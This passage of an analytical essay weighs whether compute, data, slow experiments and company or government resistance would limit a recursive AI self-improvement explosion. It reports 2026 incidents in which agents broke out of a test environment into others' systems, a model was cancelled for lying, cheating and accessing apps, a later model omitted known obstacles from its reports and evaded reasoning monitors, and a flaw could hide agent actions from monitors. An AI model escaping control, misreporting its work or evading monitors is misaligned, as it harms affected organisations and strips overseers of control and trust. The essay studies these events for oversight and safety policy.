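Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes. Once the second version accounts for training compute, differences in compute per employee come only from headcount, which makes a result near zero much less surprising. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

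The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of roughly 300 instead of none. The statistical uncertainty is large enough that the true figure could still be above 1.

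### Smaller, better and cheaper experiments

Much therefore depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. A crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether improvements discovered in small models also work in large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute that one full-sized experiment needs.

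Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, expects AI researchers to do this increasingly well. They could also choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every step of the work more efficient. The gains from choosing better can be large, but they are limited. Suppose that 10 of every 100 experiments produce something useful. Researchers who could recognise 80 of the 90 failures in advance would get the same results from 20 experiments, a fivefold saving. With perfect foresight they would need only 10, and any further gain would have to come from better ideas or experiments that use fewer resources.

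Experiments need less compute as software improves. If training needs half as much, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Davidson thinks this undermines the objection, since the number of experiments, which was supposed to be fixed, grows along with labour. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same improvement makes the largest models better too. It helps research runs and frontier runs equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Running more experiments of a fixed size can help a researcher learn whether a method works at all, but it may not help them learn how the method behaves in the next leading model.

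Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

This is a good argument against an elasticity close to zero. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few innovations may account for much of the measured progress, and that these work better at larger scales. If so, some of the apparent software progress came from larger training runs and wouldn't have happened on fixed hardware. Steady progress in the past is then weaker evidence that researchers can make progress with only small experiments.

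Forethought is more persuasive when it argues that figures from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. Factory studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion might change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become faster and cleverer as well. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. AI researchers can also run smaller experiments that use less compute, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

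Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if they have to run experiments to find the best new way of working.

He concludes that *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1, largely because he finds low ceilings on the speed of research implausible. He infers that compute is unlikely to block an explosion early on. But once labour has grown a thousandfold, research is only a third as fast when *σ* is 0.83 as when it is 1, as the table shows. At a hundred thousand times the labour, it is about a sixteenth as fast.

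Even with an elasticity of exactly 1, growth might not accelerate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort, because AI companies spend roughly that share of their research money on it. Labour accounts for the other third, so fixed hardware cuts the returns to software research, *λ*/*β*, to a third of their value. That puts all of their estimates below the threshold of 1. Their central estimate for language models, which Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives as 1.89, would fall to 0.63. If compute's share were one third, it would fall only to 1.26, and growth could still accelerate.

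Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He defines an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) within a year, without new hardware. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 32, a rise of that size takes 19 years. His estimate therefore depends on a higher ceiling, on ideas becoming harder to find only slowly, or on experiments that need less and less compute.

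Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how often methods that work in small models fail in large ones. The second test would directly address the main disagreement, but only a few companies have enough compute to run it at the largest scale.

### Chips to run the AI researchers

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Tadepalli models this limit separately by dividing software progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform, and efficiency is the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

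Progress stalls if AI improves only in efficiency or only in the range of tasks it can do. If AI becomes very efficient but can do only some of the tasks, the people doing the rest limit research output. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. If AI can do half the work, even unlimited AI labour raises output to only about six times what the people could produce alone. At 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. If AI can do nearly everything but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

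An explosion requires progress in both capability and efficiency to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1. From recent trends, he estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency return was the lower one in 80 percent of draws, and uncertainty about efficiency's rate of progress contributed more to the overall uncertainty than all the other inputs together.

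Tadepalli's high figure for capability relies on the strong assumption that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. He uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people can still do. Some short tasks might remain difficult for other reasons, such as a lack of clear feedback.

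The model also leaves out compute for training and experiments. Some of the 49 percent of cases might therefore fizzle out for lack of compute, which is the concern Whitfill and Wu raise.

### Linked research sectors

A software feedback loop that would die out on its own could still produce explosive growth if it also led to better chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and compute. Growth becomes explosive in the model if these two kinds of feedback together are stronger than diminishing returns.

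An invented example with only software and chips shows how this works:

1. The supply of AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the performance of chips.
2. AI does all the software research. Each doubling of research effort yields 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, so by itself this loop slows down.
3. AI also does 5 percent of the work in chip research. If the elasticity between tasks is 1, doubling AI labour raises research effort on chips by a twentieth of a doubling.
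4. Each doubling of that effort yields seven doublings of chip performance, close to one estimate for past hardware research. The chip loop therefore adds 0.35.
5. Each doubling of AI labour now leads to 1.15 further doublings, and growth accelerates.

A small amount of automation matters so much here because chip research has had unusually high returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their results, that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in ordinary goods production. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth would be 13 percent. Automating 8 percent would double long-run growth.

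In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model's growth rate becomes infinite within six years.

The low thresholds and the six-year figure both depend on an elasticity of 1 between tasks, so work that only people can do never sets a ceiling. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important but say the simulation leaves them out. They also note that growth just above the threshold might take many decades to become infinite. The six-year result is best read as an example of what the feedback loops could do if nothing slowed them.

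Still, the model corrects a weakness in arguments that hold hardware fixed. Those arguments can show that software alone wouldn't cause an explosion, but better chips and more investment could still lead to one that starts more slowly.

### Data and slow experiments

AI can produce some of its own training data. It can write many mathematical problems, attempt them and keep the solutions that pass an automatic check. Games such as Go provide a similar check, but many research skills have no such check. For example, a decision to pursue one line of research may look good for months before it turns out to be a mistake.

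Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an argument from Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, that a shortage of data will slow any intelligence explosion. AI research requires good judgement about what to try, and experience coordinating teams and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Making AI systems learn more from each example doesn't solve the problem if the examples don't exist.

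Reed thinks companies could create the data, but slowly. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months. He also expects that the first attempt to use the recordings would fail and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. Such delays could add several years to a takeoff.

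Davidson replies that much more efficient learning is possible, because people already do it. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than self-driving cars have needed. An AI system that had learned to pick up new digital skills this quickly might need only a little real-world data to learn other skills. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and he expects the market to find a way to supply the data they need.

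The teenager learning to drive is good evidence of how many examples a learner needs, but a new driver sees the result of each mistake within seconds. If a research decision takes six months to show results, learning from 20 decisions in a row takes ten years. Copies of an AI system could shorten this wait by making many decisions at once and sharing the lessons, but every decision they tested would need its own experiments, so a shortage of data would become a shortage of compute.

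Reed's chip factory is also less relevant to an explosion in software, which doesn't require AI to make chips. It requires skills that AI companies' employees already have, and the companies can record much of those employees' work. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, offers more direct evidence of a shortage. He told Transformer that building these environments depends heavily on human experts, and that the number of top people available to hire in security testing is limited. He was describing current methods, and thinks this could eventually change.

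Data may also matter more than the term "algorithmic progress" suggests. Epoch AI thinks better data might account for most software progress. Ho and Whitfill say that such a finding could make them think an explosion less likely. How much less should depend on where the better data came from. AI could continue the work if it consisted of filtering and rewriting existing text, but if experts wrote new material, progress would slow once AI systems had learned what the experts could easily teach them.

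Physical experiments are harder to speed up. Self-driving cars took decades to develop and a chess program took hours, partly because developers couldn't safely let cars learn from millions of crashes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models such work by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3. With the physical inputs held fixed, a thousand times as much thinking raises research effort 126-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort can't rise more than 3.3-fold, however much thinking is added.

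The weight of 0.7 comes from labour's share of American research spending. That share includes people who do physical work, so it probably overstates the share of thinking. A formula of this kind also leaves out time. If a trial must follow patients for ten years, adding scientists or laboratories will not shorten it.

But some of these delays don't affect recursive self-improvement. Transformer gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to test. That would delay one benefit of advanced AI without delaying the next AI model. Physical experiments slow self-improvement mainly when they concern chips, robots, power supplies or other things that AI development uses.

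### Chips and electricity

The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to a 2026 figure from Epoch AI that Davidson and colleagues cite, which means it has more than tripled each year. Treating compute as fixed is a reasonable simplification for an intelligence explosion that lasts a few months, but not for one that lasts several years.

Growth in compute would allow more research without necessarily causing an explosion. If AI labour is abundant and *σ* is below 1, research output eventually grows in proportion to compute. In Jones's equation, the long-run growth rate of software efficiency is then *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of compute. If *λ*/*β* is 1.2 and compute doubles every seven months, software efficiency doubles about every six months. If compute doubled only every two years because chip supply grew more slowly, software efficiency would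 double every 20 months. Growth is exponential in both cases, and its speed depends on the supply of chips.

Limited electricity could slow the growth of compute. Suppose that chips' energy efficiency doubles every two years while total compute keeps doubling every seven months. Electricity use then grows about 2.3-fold a year. If AI used 1 percent of a country's electricity at the start, after five years it would need about two thirds of the country's initial supply. Well before then, compute would have to grow more slowly, chips' efficiency would have to improve faster, or the country would have to build power stations much faster.

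AI progress can loosen these limits. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, it also halves the electricity. AI could also design better chips, but factories would still have to make them. If each new generation takes a year to design and a year to bring into large-scale production, instant design would double the pace. Factory construction and machinery would then limit any further gain. Governments might also restrict new data centres.

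Factories and power stations are not permanent obstacles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advances in technology will produce an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration of industrial growth. Robots that built factories and power stations could eventually make chips and electricity much more plentiful, but existing factories would have to build the first robots.

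## Resistance from companies, governments and rivals

Shortages of chips and electricity would slow AI development even if nobody objected to it. Chollet also expects opposition, because he thinks self-improvement provokes processes that counteract it. For AI, these could include a company's own safety rules, new laws, and rivals who copy or attack the leader. His 2017 essay gave no reason why such opposition should keep pace with the gains from self-improvement, but AI companies paused training several times in 2026, which is some evidence for the idea.

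Resistance is friction only if it grows as AI becomes more capable. A two-week pause after an accident is just a delay. But if each generation of models leads to a longer pause than the last, the pauses could eventually take more time than better models save.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping research work in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet, then resuming it piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results) on the latest models it planned to release.

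On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its next flagship model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing a model's release because of its hacking ability.

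More delays followed in the autumn.

| What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | The July incident and early evidence about Astra | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
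| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't stay within its instructions well enough | Cancelled; a successor came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next flagship model | Safeguards not yet strong enough for the next generation | At least 6 weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date for the large run, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports why OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delay is unusual because no incident caused it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if he wasn't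 satisfied with progress on security by January.

The companies imposed all these delays on themselves, and none was a complete stop. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research in the autumn. Amodei expects that research to make up for some but by no means all of the lost time.

### How much time the companies lost

OpenAI's two general pauses took up 25 of the 153 days from July to November. If all progress had stopped during the pauses, OpenAI would have lost 16 percent of that period, and the same work would have taken about a fifth longer. Some work continued, so the pauses themselves must have caused less delay than that. But this estimate leaves out the longer wait for the largest run and the time engineers spent on security, and OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

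OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could complete unaided doubled between March and November, a period that includes both pauses. The share might have risen faster without the pauses, but they clearly didn't prevent large gains.

Anthropic's six-week delay is longer, but it affects a slower part of the process. If leading models are one to two years apart, as Davidson estimated, the delay lengthens that interval by 6 to 12 percent. If AI shortened the interval to three months, the same delay would lengthen it by almost half.

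How much a company slows recursive self-improvement also depends on what it stops doing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, so customers got a new version of Astra between two and a half and seven weeks late. But withholding a model from customers does little to slow self-improvement if the company can still use it for research. It might free up chips for research, although the company would lose revenue. The September pause affected the self-improvement loop more directly, because OpenAI stopped both training its most advanced models and using them internally.

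Monitoring also slows work after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses. A company that ran only monitored work on a fixed number of chips would get 83 percent as much done as it would without monitoring. If the overhead stays at 20 percent, every stage takes longer, but the shape of the growth curve doesn't change. If the overhead rose to 100 percent, the company would get half as much done, and at 500 percent it would get a sixth as much done.

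OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, so that its safeguards can keep up with their abilities. Some evidence already suggests that capable AI can speed up this work. During the September pause, teams of agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training. But more capable models may also be harder to monitor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the November model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some of the tests that monitor a model's written reasoning. We don't yet know which effect will be larger.

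Two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October. If such checks became a condition for restarting training, future pauses could be longer.

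### Calls for a slower pace

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei made a similar case in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

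Amodei published a second part on 30 November, summarised in *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. He wants Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government powers to block training or releases. He also suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

Such a waiting period would set a minimum cycle time. If each model had to help build its successor, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six rounds of improvement a year, and a 90-day wait about four. If training also took three months, there would be about two. By Ord's theorem, such a minimum would rule out infinite growth but not very fast growth. Companies could keep using an older model for research during the wait.

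On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing the next limit. This proposal would temporarily cap AI's intelligence, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit the speed of self-improvement. The cap would be much harder to enforce than the waiting period, because there is no agreed way to measure how much more intelligent than people a system is.

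These proposals have had little legal effect so far. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. American lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website.

State measures could cause delays too. An audit law such as Illinois' SB 315 would slow development mainly if companies had to wait for auditors before continuing. A pause on grid connections for data centres, like the one in Texas, causes less delay if companies can build elsewhere.

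David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large AI companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance but makers of small custom models can't. If he is right about audits and risk assessments, they would be least effective at slowing the companies closest to automating their own research. His objection applies less well to the waiting period, which would burden the fastest developers the most.

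### Why checks may weaken

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control. Axios notes that it withdrew that promise in February 2026, months before the pauses began. This is good evidence that a company may weaken a check as the time to use it approaches. But Anthropic delayed its next model in November even though no binding promise required it to, so formal commitments may be a poor guide to what companies will do.

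Competition gives each company a reason to keep going. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but the companies compete for profits and the White House doesn't want to lose its lead over China. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* describe "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The financial stakes are also high. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

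Amodei hopes that Anthropic can lead by example, because rivals tend to copy practices that help it recruit staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company is also racing towards superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. This seems right, although a company that fell far behind would probably have less influence.

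Rivalry can be an opposing process of the kind Chollet describes. For example, Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and more valuable models will presumably need stronger protection. But rivals who work faster to try to catch up reduce the leader's advantage while speeding up the whole industry.

A company can tighten its safeguards and still release a more dangerous model, as OpenAI has done. It released GPT-6 Astra in September even though it had rated the model Critical. OpenAI (2026) called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and the company warned in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI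 self-improvement.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. But according to the passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. OpenAI may have lowered its standards, but GPT-6.2 could still have been much better in this respect than the cancelled model. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

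### Whether resistance grows with capability

More capable systems may provoke stronger checks. OpenAI's rules require stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability. In August, the company began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools, while for slightly weaker models it required this only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. Anthropic delayed its next model because it wanted better safeguards for a more capable generation. According to reporting repeated by Ya Libnan, many employees at both companies already think their most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

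But resistance could also weaken as AI becomes more capable and more dangerous. A company that stops using a model loses the research the model would have done, and this loss grows as the model improves. Governments may likewise become less willing to restrict AI as their economies and armed forces come to depend on it.

An invented example shows how much depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first generation of models takes 100 days of work plus a 14-day safety delay, and each later generation takes half as much work as the one before. The table shows each generation's total time in days.

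| Safety delay | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 114 | 57 | 29 | 14 |
| Stays at 14 days | 114 | 64 | 39 | 27 |
| Doubles each time | 114 | 78 | 81 | 125 |

If the delay doubles, development is slower by the fourth generation than it was at the start, even though research is much faster. If the delay stays the same, generations keep getting shorter but never take less than 14 days. All three cases look identical in the first generation, so one year of pauses isn't enough to distinguish them.

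Events in 2026 suggest that companies have become more willing to pause, but not that they will pause for long. OpenAI's second general pause was slightly shorter than its first. Anthropic's delay was longer, but it involved a different company and stage of training, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

Better evidence would come from tracking how much of each development cycle a company spends on safety delays. If resistance is growing with capability, that share should rise even in years without serious incidents, and companies are likely to restrict internal use of their models as well as public releases. If competition is weakening the checks, companies are likely to cut pauses short when a rival is close behind. An early test will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to begin pretraining.

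## What measurements of AI development show

If friction dominates, models will keep improving at about the old pace even as AI does more of the research. If returns dominate, models will improve faster as AI's share of the work rises, and each gain in pace will help produce the next. Both sides expect AI's share to rise, so the rise alone is not evidence for either. It is more useful to compare what goes into AI research with how quickly the resulting models improve.

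A steady pace of AI progress could mean that AI help achieves little, or that it just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A faster pace could be a one-time gain. If AI assistants double every researcher's output and then add nothing more, progress is twice as fast from then on but doesn't keep accelerating.

### AI's share of the work

Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80 percent of the code Anthropic adds to its software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research led by Claude, with people supervising only the general direction, rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. Naam points out that in the same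 data Claude leads or collaborates on over 90 percent of research tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

OpenAI's figures show a similar rise. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI in a working year.

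These figures measure effort, not research progress. A model can write a lot of code that achieves little, and a researcher can spend $600 on agents that find nothing. Anthropic's much-repeated 52-fold speedup is how much faster a piece of code ran after Claude optimised it. That doesn't measure research progress either, since running the code may be only a small part of a project.

Staff estimates of their own productivity come closer to measuring AI's effect on research, but they are unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. In Anthropic's later informal Slack polls, employees who used its best internal model estimated that they were about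 12 times as productive as normal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence too, because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain doesn't necessarily produce an equal gain for the whole company.

The table lists these inputs alongside METR's measure of how fast Anthropic's models improve. Several of the figures come from a collection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

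| Measure | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding agents | 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times normal | Anthropic survey |
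| The same with its best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 times normal | Slack polls |
| Speed at which Anthropic's benchmark scores rise | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The last row, which measures output, shows by far the smallest change. The rows cover different periods, so they can't be divided by one another, but the pattern suggests that much of the extra activity does not contribute to the finished model.

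### How fast the models improve

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was for years the clearest measure of progress, but it has nearly reached its limit. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The test may not be able to distinguish a future model that manages 20 hours from one that manages 80.

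The other common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines 37 benchmarks into one score. METR used Anthropic's version of it in the most detailed outside investigation of an AI company's progress so far. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

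The acceleration is hard to see from outside because it depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of this acceleration, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. On its own, AI would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR's central figures are barely compatible with that finding, and the top of the range is well above a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further, writing in a comment TheZvi quotes that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in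 its own safety policy. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI development as a whole, and it counts against the strong form of the friction argument, which holds that the extra work doesn't make progress any faster. It doesn't show that the pace is still rising. Anthropic's estimates were at least 1.5 times with the release of Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate, which includes newer models, is higher at 1.9 times. The increase could reflect continuing acceleration, but it could also be noise, because all three figures fall within METR's interval.

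Outsiders also can't check the most important steps, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That's a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement. The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to friction. METR saw no sign of a shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

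### Other causes of faster progress

More compute is the obvious alternative explanation for the extra pace. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation. But companies also use compute to run experiments and agents, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how quickly compute for agents can grow. If the extra pace depends on spending several times more on agents every few months, it will end when companies can no longer afford those increases.

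New training methods can also produce a burst of progress. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch thinks its index began to rise faster in early 2024. AI assistance is an unlikely cause, because Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, only in February 2025, and even then studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. One influential study that year found that it slowed them down. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. Until then, a company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget.

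The choice of tests could bias the result in either direction. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may overstate general progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make even an ordinary later pace look fast. Saturated tests have the opposite effect, because even a large improvement hardly changes a score that is already near the maximum. On one benchmark that Anthropic describes, in which AI systems reproduce the results of published papers, success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

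Gains also take time to appear. OpenAI's spending per researcher quadrupled between June and August, but a model that benefits from the extra work first needs months of research and training. Scores from this autumn mostly reflect how companies worked in the spring and early summer. The training pauses of 2026 add to the delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also occur in the model without such feedback.

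This lag weakens any confident claim that friction has already prevented an intelligence explosion. It also lets people who expect an explosion explain away missing gains indefinitely, unless they say when the gains should appear. A year after the summer's jump in spending would be a fair deadline, since it leaves time for at least one full generation of models.

### Where the gains disappear

At Anthropic, much of the delay has moved to code review. Claude now writes more code than people can quickly check, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law, The Next Web reports. If the work that AI speeds up used to take 55 percent of the time and now goes four times as fast, the whole process goes 1.7 times as fast. If nothing else changes, even infinitely fast AI can't make the whole process more than 2.2 times as fast. To go beyond that, AI would have to take over the review as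 well or write code that needs less of it.

Software development outside the AI companies shows a similar loss. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly. The largest loss came between writing code and releasing software, with a further loss between release and demand. An AI company, however, is its own customer for research code, so it can use an improvement without persuading strangers to download it.

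Research requires deciding whether a result means anything, a stage that ordinary programming mostly lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but engineering wasn't the obstacle in these.

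Other evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. Choosing well between options at one point in a project is easier than noticing weeks later that the project rests on a mistake.

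### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and his colleagues, nine economists in all, combine such evidence into a single estimate. They ask whether AI could keep progress accelerating if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

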